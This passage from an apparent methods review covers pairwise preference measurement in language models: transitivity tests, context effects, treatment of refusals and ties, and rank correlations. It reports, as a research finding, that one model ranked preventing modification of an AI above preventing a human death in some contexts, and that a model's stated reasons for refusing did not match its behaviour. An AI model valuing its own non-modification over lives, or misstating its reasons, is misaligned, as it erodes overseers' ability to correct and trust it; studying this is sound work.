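Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same pattern as several orders, and that no independent evidence confirms the components. They fitted the mixture to counts pooled over all the wordings and presentation orders, so some components could correspond to particular prompts. One could test this by refitting the mixture within each condition, or by checking in the raw log whether components follow wordings.

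### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues kept their conditions separate from the start. They studied seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they took six short descriptions of violations from an existing collection, one at each of six levels of severity. In one physical-care violation, a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture. The seven violations at each level make 21 pairs. Five models chose the morally worse violation in every pair, in both presentation orders, giving 60 sets of 21 choices.

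The researchers read each choice probability from the first token of the answer, with reasoning turned off, so the sets contain no sampling noise. They tested every set in three ways. A set passes the *weak* test if its majority choices fit one order. It passes the *decisive* test if every choice in that order also has a probability of at least 0.9. It passes the *mixture* test if some mixture of orders reproduces all 21 probabilities. The triangle condition doesn't guarantee this for seven items, but a computer can check it directly by searching for suitable weights on the 5,040 possible orders.

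| Model | Weak test, sets passed of 12 | Decisive test, sets passed of 12 | Mixture test, sets passed of 12 | Average of all 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 10 | 6 | 5 | Passes weak and mixture tests |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 9 | 0 | 5 | Passes weak and mixture tests |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 7 | 1 | 3 | Passes weak and mixture tests |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 6 | 0 | 0 | Passes weak and mixture tests |
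| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 4 | 1 | 0 | Fails all three |
| **Total** | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | |

Gemini's results are the clearest example of a pooling artefact. None of its 12 sets fits a mixture of orders, but their average does. The four orderly averages are also very similar, and all put physical care first and loyalty last. The researchers conclude that averaging created this shared moral hierarchy.

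According to the paper, the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of their separate sets, but in its detailed results GPT-5.2's ranking at the fourth level of severity is the same as its pooled ranking, in both presentation orders. The models may also agree with each other because they were responding to severity rather than to the principles, since human raters judged the physical-care violation more serious than the loyalty violation at every level.

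The separate sets are also more orderly than you might expect from only 36 of 60 passing the weak test. If all 21 choices in a set were coin flips, only 0.24% of sets would pass. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 contain just one circular triad out of 35, which gives a zeta of 0.93. Across all 60 sets, the violations listed in the paper add up to 39 circular triads out of 2,100, or 1.9%, which isn't far from the rates in much larger studies of preferences.

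Presentation order is a bigger problem. Reversing it changed the result in 26 of 30 cases, and in some of them it almost reversed the ranking. At the highest severity, Grok ranked liberty first and loyalty last in one order, but loyalty first and liberty last in the other. Position decided 20 of the 21 majority choices, since they changed when the order was reversed.

The second of these sets still passed all three tests. Position bias can produce a perfect ranking if the researcher lays out the pairs in a regular way. If the item higher on some list always appears first, a model that always picks the first option will rank the items in list order, with no loops. When each pair is shown in only one order, the choices can therefore look orderly because of position rather than content.

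Averaging over the two presentation orders is the usual remedy for this bias, and it shouldn't count as an artefact in the way that averaging over different violations does. Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and violations together, so their pooled results don't show which average made the choices look orderly. Averaging only over the two orders at each level of severity, then testing the resulting 30 sets, would separate the two effects.

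### Why the studies differ on mixtures

Chawla and colleagues find that mixtures of orders describe models' choices well, while Wasson and colleagues find that most sets of choices don't fit any mixture. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they used very different standards to test the fit.

Chawla and colleagues ask whether a mixture predicts choices better than a single scale does. A mixture can do so even if many of its predicted probabilities are slightly off. Wasson and colleagues require an exact fit, within a numerical tolerance that the paper gives only as a symbol. Even very consistent choices can fail this test. If a model chooses A over B and B over C, each with probability 0.99, it must choose A over C with probability at least 0.98 to fit a mixture, so 0.95 fails. At least three of the eight sets that passed the decisive test failed the mixture test, although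 their choices were not disorderly.

The mixture of Bradley–Terry models is a special case of the general mixture of orders. For instance, choosing by coin flip is equivalent to drawing every possible order equally often. The Bradley–Terry mixture therefore couldn't reproduce any of the 47 failing sets exactly, however many components it had, but it might approximate some of them closely.

The tests also use different units of analysis. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over eight conditions, which can only make a mixture easier to fit. When Wasson and colleagues pooled their data, four of the five models passed the mixture test. Pooling may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

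Comparisons with people need similar caution. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the human study whose method Wasson and colleagues followed, every participant's choices satisfied the mixture model. But researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from a limited number of answers, and a statistical test on those estimates allows for small deviations that an exact test would count as violations.

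The studies also used different models. Wasson and colleagues mostly used commercial models and turned reasoning off because they needed first-token probabilities. Chawla and colleagues used smaller open models, several of which reason before answering. It is unclear whether reasoning makes choices more orderly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens followed the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, substantially better. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that reasoning made Qwen3 models' comparisons of numerical facts more consistent, but not fully so. In many cases the model seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any numbers.

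In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by contrast, asking four small models to explain their reasoning before answering increased their position bias. The estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and changed from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen 3 8B, a larger bias toward the opposite position.

The answer also depends on how a study scores consistency. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tested reasoning models, counts a choice that changes with presentation order as a failure of completeness, not transitivity. A model whose position bias grows could therefore score worse on completeness while its transitivity score stays the same.

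Chawla and colleagues tested both Qwen 2.5 14B and DeepSeek-R1 14B, a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1's excess shortfall from strong transitivity was smaller than Qwen 2.5's on jokes (0.024 against 0.038), city populations (0.017 against 0.030) and half-lives (0.021 against 0.055), but about twice as large on the moral dilemmas (0.078 against 0.039). The two models differ in more than reasoning, so this is only suggestive, but turning reasoning on might not have made the moral choices in Wasson and colleagues' study any more orderly.

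### The task around the question

If a model has several orders, the task may determine which one it follows. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by asking the same pairwise questions in five contexts. In four of them, the model made the choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The fifth was the bare question that most preference studies use. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned briefly before each answer and made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

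In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and how democratic they are. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed most often (33 of 60 tests) and Llama 3.1 8B's least often (15 of 60).

The researchers also varied the wording and the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B. Context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, paraphrasing in 10% and temperature in 5%. Since about 5% of such tests will be significant by chance, temperature had no detectable effect, and paraphrasing had little. Checking several paraphrases of one bare question, as many studies do, is therefore a poor test of whether the ranking will hold in a different task.

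The other experiment tested every pair from a set of 50 outcomes similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order hardly changed. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The average shift was only 2.5 places. Outcomes involving animals moved by 3.1 places on average and those involving human life by 2.9, while world events such as nuclear war moved by 1.4.

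Small shifts like these can change a main finding. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing modification of an AI above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

The distances between outcomes were less stable than their order. Trhlik and colleagues set the value of "no change" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's score by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios, one per context, was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of this difference must be sampling error, because five estimates of the same ratio would still vary. Ratios are especially erratic when the outcome in the denominator is close to "no change", because its score is near zero. The researchers call these ratios exchange rates, but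 they aren't prices, because they are based on how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another.

This study supports several orders more directly than a fitted mixture does, because the researchers set the contexts instead of inferring them. The orders also have much in common. But fitting one scale per context assumes that each context has an order, and the high correlation across all 50 outcomes can't confirm this for close pairs. A model writing a Reddit post may also be predicting what Reddit users would say, and the researchers didn't try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences.

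A ranking from bare questions is a ranking for one particular context, and possibly an unusual one, rather than a neutral baseline. On subjective and objective traits together, all five models favoured countries of the Global North more under the bare question than on average across contexts, and favoured the Global South more in video scripts. In the ranking of outcomes, the bare question differed from the other contexts more than any context except Reddit.

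Averaging over contexts doesn't produce a neutral ranking either, because the result depends on how much weight each context gets, as the example with three wordings showed. A pooled ranking makes sense when the weights match a known pattern of use, such as the mix of tasks an application handles. Otherwise, it is safer to fit each context separately, combine only the pairs that have the same order in every context, and report the rest by context.

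## Refusals, ties and missing comparisons

In the four-item example, the language model picked one of the two items in all 540 comparisons. Real models often decline to choose, call the items equal or answer that it depends. The researcher then has to decide how to record these responses in the win matrix, and that decision can move an item from first place to last.

### Four kinds of non-answer

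| | Example | What it may mean | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | "I can't choose between these two people." | The model is avoiding the question, or avoiding one of the answers | Count refusals by pair, order and wording |
| **Stated tie** | "Both matter equally." | The items are close in strength | Keep it as a tie |
| **"It depends"** | "That depends on whose data it is." | The preference changes with the circumstances | Ask again with the circumstances filled in |
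| **Unreadable answer** | "The second one", when the parser expects "B" | The model chose, but the software missed it | Reread the raw response |

A stated tie is evidence about the options' strengths, and "it depends" suggests that the model may have more than one preference order. Fixing the parser usually recovers an unreadable answer. Refusals are the hardest to handle, because the reason for a refusal may be related to which option the model would have chosen.

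In the downloadable data from the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, "tie" can mean either that the model refused to choose or that its choice changed with the order of the options. The website ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model answers questions such as "Who do you care about more?" once in each order, and the file for each question records the result for a pair as "A", "B" or "tie". Counting these ties as half a win for each side would treat a refusal as evidence that the model likes both equally. The site's own rankings avoid this because the researchers drop refusals and unreadable replies before fitting the Bradley–Terry model. The files also list the winner in each order, which should make it possible to separate the two kinds of tie.

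### When it is safe to drop refusals

Dropping refusals doesn't bias the Bradley–Terry strengths if, within each pair, the model is equally likely to refuse whichever item it would have chosen. For example, if the model would have chosen A 60 times and B 30 times but refuses a third of the questions in this way, about 40 and 20 choices remain, so the odds are still 2 to 1. Only precision is lost, with the standard error of the log-odds rising from 0.224 to 0.274. The refusal rate can also differ between pairs, even 5% for one and 80% for another, without causing bias.

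Lin and Lensenmayer (2026), in *JP-TL-Bench*, describe a case where this condition probably holds. Their benchmark has a judge model compare translations between Japanese and English. If the judge declines because the source text triggers a safety filter, they drop the comparison. Both translations have the same source text, so the refusal probably has little to do with which one the judge would have picked. But if a model refuses to translate, they count that as a loss, because a missing translation is a failure at the task. A preference study has no comparable reason to count a refusal as a loss.

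When refusal rates differ between pairs, the items are no longer compared against the same mix of opponents. A Bradley–Terry fit adjusts for this, but plain win rates don't.

The condition must also hold within each presentation order. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety ask each question once per order, so if the model refuses once, only one order has an answer and position bias no longer cancels for that pair.

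### When the model avoids one of the answers

The harder case is when the chance of a refusal depends on the item the model would have chosen. Let q_i be the probability that the model answers when its choice would be item *i*. Otherwise it refuses. In a comparison between *i* and *j*,

P(answers and picks i) = q_i × s_i / (s_i + s_j)

P(answers and picks j) = q_j × s_j / (s_i + s_j)

To get the chance of *i* among the answered comparisons, we divide the first line by the sum of the two:

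P(i over j, given an answer) = q_i s_i / (q_i s_i + q_j s_j)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each item's strength s_i replaced by s_i × q_i. If *q* is the same for every item, it cancels and the ranking is right. If *q* varies between items, the fit converges on the wrong strengths as the data grow.

Suppose the model refuses 75% of the time when it would have chosen A, and never otherwise. It would have chosen A 212 times, so it refuses 159 of the 540 comparisons.

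| Pair | Record without refusals | Refusals | Record of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A–B** | 60–30 | 45 | 15–30 |
| **A–C** | 72–18 | 54 | 18–18 |
| **A–D** | 80–10 | 60 | 20–10 |
| **B–C** | 60–30 | 0 | 60–30 |
| **B–D** | 72–18 | 0 | 72–18 |
| **C–D** | 60–30 | 0 | 60–30 |

A's strength falls from 8 to 8 × 0.25 = 2, and the other strengths stay the same. The next table compares this with two other ways of treating the refusals. In both, every pair has 90 comparisons again, so the options rank in order of total wins.

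| Treatment of the refusals | Result for A, B, C and D | A's rank |
|---|---|---|
| **No refusals occur** | Strengths 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 | 1st |
| **Drop them** | Strengths 2 : 4 : 2 : 1 | Tied for 2nd |
| **Give each item half a win** | Total wins 132.5, 184.5, 135 and 88 | 3rd |
| **Count them as losses for A** | Total wins 53, 207, 162 and 118 | 4th |

The last treatment produces the worst error of the three, though a researcher could easily conclude that the model objects to A, since every refused question included it.

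Consistency checks on the answered comparisons won't reveal the problem. Strengths of 2:4:2:1 reproduce every answered record exactly, so the chi-squared total is 0. The answered comparisons contain no circular triads and satisfy weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity. The strengths would also predict held-out pairs as well as any ranking could.

Asking again until the model answers doesn't help either. If each attempt is independent, the answers have the same distribution as those left after dropping refusals, so 90 answers about A and B would split about 30 to 60. The win matrix would look complete, and the only trace of the refusals would be the number of attempts per answer, which would average 2 for A–B, 2.5 for A–C and 3 for A–D. A researcher who retries questions should keep the attempt counts.

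Token probabilities can hide refusals in the same way. In the A–B comparison, the model's probabilities would be about 0.17 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.50 for the start of a refusal. Dividing A's probability by the sum of A's and B's gives A about a 33% chance, as if the model preferred B.

### What the evidence shows about refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that refusals are related to preferences. Posing as a user who had won $1,000, they asked five unnamed frontier models which of two entities to donate it to. They asked about all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities, three times in each order. When a model refused, they repeated the question up to 100 times and counted the attempts.

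The entities had already been ranked using a different question: which of two had the more positive impact on the world? All five models refused more often when the donation question involved an entity they ranked low. The rank correlations between an entity's place in the ranking and its number of retries ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. When both entities in a pair ranked low, refusals were also more common than their separate effects would predict.

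The correlations are strong, but they use averages over the 71 pairs that include each entity. For single questions, the two entities' rankings explained only 5 to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts. One model reached the limit of 100 attempts in 37% of the data, so its counts are partly guesswork. The other four models still showed the pattern when the researchers left out cases that reached the limit.

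This doesn't show whether dropping refusals is safe. The models refused more often when an entity was unpopular, but their refusals may not have depended on which of the two entities they would have chosen. In that case, the answered comparisons are unbiased. If the models were instead more likely to refuse when they would have picked an unpopular entity, the fitted distances would be too large but the order would be right. In the four-item example, if the probability of answering were 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 when the model would have picked the first, second, third and fourth item, the fitted strengths would be 64:16:4:1 instead of 8:4:2:1.

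The order changes only if the model is much more likely to refuse when it would have picked a strong item. This seems most likely when the preferred answer is the controversial one. For example, a model trained not to favour politicians might refuse mainly when it would have picked a politician.

In another of Slama and colleagues' tests, the models answered reading questions for a user who promised to donate the prize money to one of the entities. One model again refused more often for entities it ranked low (a correlation of 0.69), but another refused more often for those it ranked high (−0.54). A third showed no significant effect, and the remaining two didn't refuse. The model that refused more often for high-ranked entities had done the opposite in the donation question, so we can't assume that a model's refusals follow the same pattern in every task.

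The reasons models give for refusing are also unreliable. One of the models cited the need to stay neutral in 87 to 94% of its refusals to give donation advice, whether the entities were popular or unpopular. Yet its refusals had a correlation of 0.76 with its own ranking.

### When both items score low

A simple way to explain the extra refusals in pairs of low-ranked items is to treat refusing as a third option with its own strength, s_0:

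P(refuses) = s_0 / (s_i + s_j + s_0)

If s_0 is 1, the language model refuses 6% of the time when both items have strength 8, 11% when one has strength 8 and the other 0.1, and 83% when both have strength 0.1. Under this statistical model, refusals don't change the odds between the two items, so dropping them is harmless. But it leaves few answers for pairs at the bottom of the ranking. Out of 90 questions about two items of strength 0.1, only about 15 would get an answer.

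Items that never win cause a problem. Suppose a researcher asks the model to compare X and Y with the same popular item, 90 times each. X loses all 90 comparisons, while Y loses 10 and the model refuses the other 80. Neither has a finite estimated strength, so the researcher adds a prior of half a win to each side of both pairings. The estimated odds are then 181 to 1 against X but only 21 to 1 against Y. Y ranks above X only because the model refused more of its comparisons. It is better to report X and Y as tied at the bottom than to publish an order that comes from the prior.

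This problem arose in an experiment where GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among 12 tasks: five attractive ones such as writing a poem, five harmful ones such as designing a deadly virus, "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". When the models could answer freely, they often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which made the intervals for those tasks much wider. In a second format, the models had to choose one of the two options. Both formats ranked the same tasks above and below "Do nothing", but often gave different distances.

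The missing answers can't be the whole explanation, because some intervals from the two formats didn't overlap. The free format let the models reason before choosing, which may have changed their choices. In one refusal, Haiku 4.5 wrote that it had no hidden preference between bad options. If that is accurate, the forced format created an order between options the model had no preference between.

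### Adding an opt-out to the list

Including "Do nothing" as an item lets the researcher measure whether the model would rather avoid a task. Anthropic did this for its 2025 system card for Claude 4. The company gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks, told the model to complete the one it preferred and calculated Elo ratings over 75 rounds. The list included several opt-out tasks, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction", and Anthropic used their average rating as the zero point.

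A score below zero means that the model generally preferred opting out to doing the task. Scores were below zero for 87.2% of the harmful tasks but only 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact.

The opt-out helps less with ranking harmful tasks against each other. A model that objects to a harmful task can choose "Do nothing" when the two are paired, but it still has no acceptable answer when both options are harmful tasks. The researcher could add "neither" as a third option to every question, but then choosing A over B would also mean choosing A over opting out. "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction" may get different ratings, so it is sensible to average several versions of the opt-out, as Anthropic did.

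*Task Preferences*, an April 2026 summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's test of the model's preferences using pairwise choices among 3,600 synthetic tasks. Ratings of a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the choices. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that this model favoured creative and narrative tasks more than Opus 4.8 did. Such differences come from comparing tasks with one another, so they don't show for which tasks either model would rather do nothing.

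### Ties and Davidson's model

The simplest treatment of a stated tie is to give each item half a win, but this makes the distances too small. In 1970 Davidson added ties to the Bradley–Terry model directly:

P(picks i) = s_i / Z

P(picks j) = s_j / Z

P(tie) = λ √(s_i s_j) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ sets how common ties are. For any positive λ, ties are most likely between equally strong items. With λ at 1, the model predicts a tie 33% of the time between equal items, 32% when one is twice as strong as the other, and 24% when it is eight times as strong.

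If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties doesn't distort the strengths, because the chance that *i* is chosen in the remaining answers is still s_i / (s_i + s_j). But it discards the evidence that tied items are close. Counting a tie as half a win for each item shrinks odds of 8 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1 when the tie parameter λ is 1. Fitting Davidson's model avoids both problems and adds only one parameter, λ.

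*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this model to rank language models by how well their answers followed a written set of values. Other language models served as judges and could declare a tie. Some judges do this more readily than others, so *EigenBench* estimated a separate λ for each. For Claude 3.5 Haiku playing 20 historical figures, λ ranged from 1.15 to 1.62, which means ties in 37 to 45% of comparisons between equally good answers.

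When a judge picked different winners in the two presentation orders, Chang and colleagues recorded both verdicts as ties. This makes sense if flips come from close pairs, as they often do, but it makes a judge with a strong position bias look indifferent. Ties can also have causes that Davidson's model doesn't cover. The researchers found many ties when the values were about ecology, because few of the questions related to it. Those ties reflect how relevant the questions were rather than how equal the answers were.

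Davidson's model is a poor fit for refusals. In the example, the language model refuses most often on A–D, the most lopsided pair, and never on B–C, which is much closer. If we enter the refusals as ties, Davidson's model ranks A third. When every pair is compared equally often, Davidson's ranking depends only on each item's wins plus half its ties, so it always matches the ranking from the half-a-win method. The poor fit would at least be obvious here, because no single λ can produce refusal rates of 67% for A–D and zero for B–C.

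### Modelling refusals and setting bounds

We could instead estimate the strengths and the answering probabilities together. If refusals depend on the would-be choice, the refusal rate for a pair is

P(refuses) = 1 − (q_i s_i + q_j s_j) / (s_i + s_j)

Fitting this model to the example's answers and refusals exactly recovers the correct strengths (8:4:2:1) and *q* values (0.25 for A and 1 for the others).

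A different explanation fits the same data equally well. Suppose the strengths really are 2:4:2:1, and the model refuses 50% of A–B questions, 60% of A–C questions and 67% of A–D questions, whichever item it would have chosen. The expected numbers of answers and refusals are the same under both explanations. More data of this kind can't show which one is right, so the corrected ranking depends on the assumption about why the model refuses.

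A refusal model can help find which items, orders and wordings produce refusals, as Slama and colleagues' regression did for entities, but it can't recover the missing choices on its own.

The researcher can avoid the assumption by computing best-case and worst-case bounds, assigning all of a pair's refusals first to one item and then to the other. In the example, A would win between 15 and 60 of its 90 comparisons with B, between 18 and 72 with C, and between 20 and 80 with D. A could therefore rank anywhere from first to last. The majority choices of B over C, B over D and C over D don't change, because the model didn't refuse any of those questions.

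These bounds are narrow enough to be useful only when refusals are rare. If one item wins 58 comparisons and the other 28, with four refusals, the first item's share is between 64% and 69%. Refusals can't change the majority winner of a pair if its lead is larger than the number of refusals.

When the bounds are too wide, the researcher can ask how uneven the refusals would have to be to change the result. The true odds of *i* over *j* are the observed odds multiplied by q_j / q_i. In the example, the model's answers favour B over A by 2 to 1. A is the true favourite only if the model is less than half as likely to answer when it would choose A as when it would choose B. Here it was a quarter as likely, so the observed order is wrong. Reporting this threshold lets readers judge whether such a difference is plausible for the items being compared.

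### Should the researcher force a choice?

Forcing the model to pick one of the two items removes most of the missing data, but it may also record preferences the model doesn't have. *Mind the Gap* used LitmusValues to test how much the format matters. This protocol, from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, takes 16 values from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles and ranks them both from abstract questions and from dilemmas. In the dilemmas, each of the two actions supports one or more values. When the model picks an action, every value it supports gets a win and every value the other action supports gets a loss.

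The researchers asked 24 models both kinds of question, with and without the extra options "equal" and "it depends". They dropped these neutral answers before ranking the values. Between 48.2% and 100% of answers to the abstract questions were neutral, depending on the model.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| **Forced choice** | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
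| **Neutral answers allowed** | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| **Neutral answers allowed** | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row is the best evidence here against forcing abstract choices. It suggests that many of the forced answers were close to arbitrary, and that dropping them left the preferences that also guided the model's choices in the dilemmas. At temperature 0, a model with no real preference would still have given a firm answer, perhaps based on the order or wording. This explanation could be tested by recomputing the correlation from the forced answers, using only the pairs on which the model was decisive in the other format. If the correlation rose by a similar amount, the weak pairs would explain the difference, rather than some other effect of the extra options.

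Many models gave so many neutral answers to the dilemmas that few choices remained, and a ranking based on a handful of choices is mostly noise. The drop in the third row therefore doesn't show that the models' values and choices conflict. The same problem can affect the abstract questions. The 16 values form 120 pairs, and each model is asked about every pair in both orders and five wordings, which makes 1,200 questions. A model that gives neutral answers 95% of the time leaves about 60 choices for the 120 pairs.

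Neutral options can also be misleading. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave models incomplete lists of a person's preferences and asked whether the person preferred one item to another. Models often failed to notice when the lists didn't determine the answer, unless they were prompted to consider that possibility. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 then chose it even when the answer did follow from the lists. The comparison is loose because these questions had correct answers, unlike questions about a model's own preferences, but a model may similarly say "it depends" out of habit when it does have a consistent preference.

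The donation study supports forcing more directly. Slama and colleagues prompted the models to begin their answers with a statement of compliance, or wrote that statement for them, and got valid answers to more than 90% of questions. The forced preferences were not arbitrary. Rankings from the pairwise questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with rankings from the donation questions, and at 0.80 to 0.91 with the amounts the models recommended when dividing $100,000 among 36 entities. The pairwise rankings had almost no correlation with alphabetical order, which the models could reproduce nearly perfectly when asked.

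But these correlations mostly show that one set of forced answers predicts another. They can't show that the model would have made the same choices if it could refuse. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts made the test less realistic. If the aim is to describe what users see, refusals are part of the result.

Using both formats is more informative than using either alone. A researcher can ask every question first with refusals and neutral answers allowed, then again with a forced choice, and keep both records. In the example, B led A 30 to 15 among the free answers, but A might lead B 60 to 30 when a choice is forced. This would suggest that the model had refused mainly when it would have chosen A, though the forced format could also have changed its preference. The pairs without refusals help distinguish these explanations. If B–C, B–D and C–D have the same records in both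 formats, the format probably has no general effect, and the forced answers are the better guide to A's place. If those records differ too, the researcher should publish the two rankings separately and treat A's position as unresolved.

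## Comparing two rankings with Kendall's tau

The three treatments of refusals turned the order A, B, C, D into three different rankings. Kendall's tau measures how far each is from the original. A pair of items is *concordant* if both rankings put the same item higher and *discordant* if they put different items higher.

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

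Counting each refusal as half a win produced the ranking B, C, A, D. When this ranking is compared with A, B, C, D, the pairs A–B and A–C are discordant and the other four are concordant, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Counting refusals as losses for A produced B, C, D, A. All three of A's pairs are now discordant and the other three pairs are concordant, so tau is 0.

Dropping the refusals put B first and D last, with A and C tied in between. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and *tau-b* adjusts the denominator for it:

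tau-b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(pairs not tied in ranking 1 × pairs not tied in ranking 2)

Here tau-b is (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. Tau-b equals tau when there are no ties, and it can't reach 1 if only one of the rankings has ties. For example, a ranking with A first, B and C tied, and D last has a tau-b of 0.91 with the ranking A, B, C, D, even though no pair is discordant.

Spearman's rho, the other common measure, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. If *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are no ties, then

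rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

| Treatment of the refusals | Ranking | Tau-b with A, B, C, D | Rho with A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drop them** | B, then A and C tied, then D | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| **Give each item half a win** | B, C, A, D | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| **Count them as losses for A** | B, C, D, A | 0 | −0.20 |

Rho squares the differences, so one item that moves far counts for much more than several items that each move a little. In the last row, A fell three places, which makes rho negative even though half the pairs agree.

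Tau and rho can differ on long lists too. If the last of 50 items moves to first place, 49 pairs change order. The same number change order if we split the original list into 16 groups of three neighbours and one group of two, then reverse each group. Tau is 0.92 in both cases, but rho is 0.88 after the single move and 0.99 after the local reversals.

Spearman's rho is usually larger than Kendall's tau. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.43 corresponds to a rho of about 0.61, so one study's tau shouldn't be compared directly with another's rho. Tau is easier to interpret for pairwise choices because it counts pairs.

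### Why "different from zero" is the wrong test

Statistical software usually reports whether tau differs significantly from zero. If two rankings of *n* items are unrelated and have no ties, the standard error of tau is

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of tau is 0.49 for 4 items, 0.25 for 10, 0.185 for 16 and 0.10 for 50. (For rho it is 1/√(n − 1), or 0.58 for 4 items and 0.26 for 16.) Four items are too few for a useful two-sided test, because even a perfect match isn't significant at the 5% level. There are only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in 24 and exactly reversed just as often, which gives a p-value of 2/24, or about 0.083.

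With more items, the test becomes too easy to pass. For 16 values, as in *Mind the Gap*, a tau of 0.37 is significant even though the rankings disagree about 38 of the 120 pairs. A significant result shows only that the rankings have something in common. Two rankings of outcomes can pass mainly because both put disasters such as nuclear war near the bottom, even if they disagree about much of the rest.

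For the 3,302 values taken from Claude's conversations, the standard error is 0.012, so a tau of 0.03 would be statistically significant. Tim reports in *brief explorations in llm value rankings* that Claude's values and Grok's are negatively correlated on this list. But Zhang and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the models disagreed strongly, which would lower any correlation between models.

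### Agreement between two runs

Noise in either ranking lowers tau, even if the model's preferences are the same in both. In the four-item example, two runs with 90 independent comparisons per pair would almost always give the same order. With nine comparisons per pair, tau would average about 0.84. A tau of 0.84 between two question formats, with nine comparisons per pair in each, would therefore not be evidence that the format matters.

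It is much better to compare the tau between two rankings with the tau between two runs of the same procedure than with zero. To compare two formats, a researcher can run each one twice, which gives one tau within each format and four between them. If all four between-format values are clearly lower than both within-format values, the format probably changes the ranking. If one format is only noisier than the other, the between-format values should usually fall between the two within-format values.

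If a second run is too expensive, the researcher can split the prompts at random into two halves and rank the items separately on each half. Each half contains less data than a full run, so the two rankings agree less closely than rankings from two full runs would. The comparison between formats should therefore use half-sized datasets too.

The second run also has to vary whatever the researcher regards as noise, such as the scenarios. If it only repeats identical prompts at temperature 0, almost any other change will look large by comparison.

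In Jee and Shaw's study of films, rankings from different wordings of the preference question agreed about as well as rankings from repeat runs of one wording. But asking for a recommendation for a general audience changed the ranking far more than noise would explain.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard publishes separate rankings for four questions about people, three about companies and two about countries. The model judges each pair once in each order, so there is no second run to compare with. If a country ranks higher on trust than on influence, the published confidence intervals give some idea of whether the difference is noise, but they can't replace a repeat run.

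High agreement between runs doesn't make a ranking accurate. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models compare arguments from 20 debates and fitted Bradley–Terry rankings to the verdicts. At most 7.75% of verdicts changed across three runs. Yet even for the best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, correlations with rankings based on human judgements were between 0.327 and 0.477, depending on the coefficient. Noise in the human rankings may explain part of the gap, but only one person judged each pair, so the level of agreement between human judges is unknown.

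### Few loops and stable rankings are different things

A chooser can avoid loops in every run and still produce a different ranking each time. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that draws a random order for each run and answers every question according to it. Each run has a zeta of 1, but the rankings from two runs have an average tau of 0. Conversely, a chooser that always gives the same circular answers has a low zeta but produces the same ranking every time.

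In simulations of the Bradley–Terry model, tau rose with zeta and was also higher for longer lists. At a zeta of 0.5, the tau between two runs was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100. Each item on the longer list is compared with 99 others instead of 19, so more of the noise averages out. Ranking the items with the Bradley–Terry model, by total wins or with Rank Centrality gave nearly the same results.

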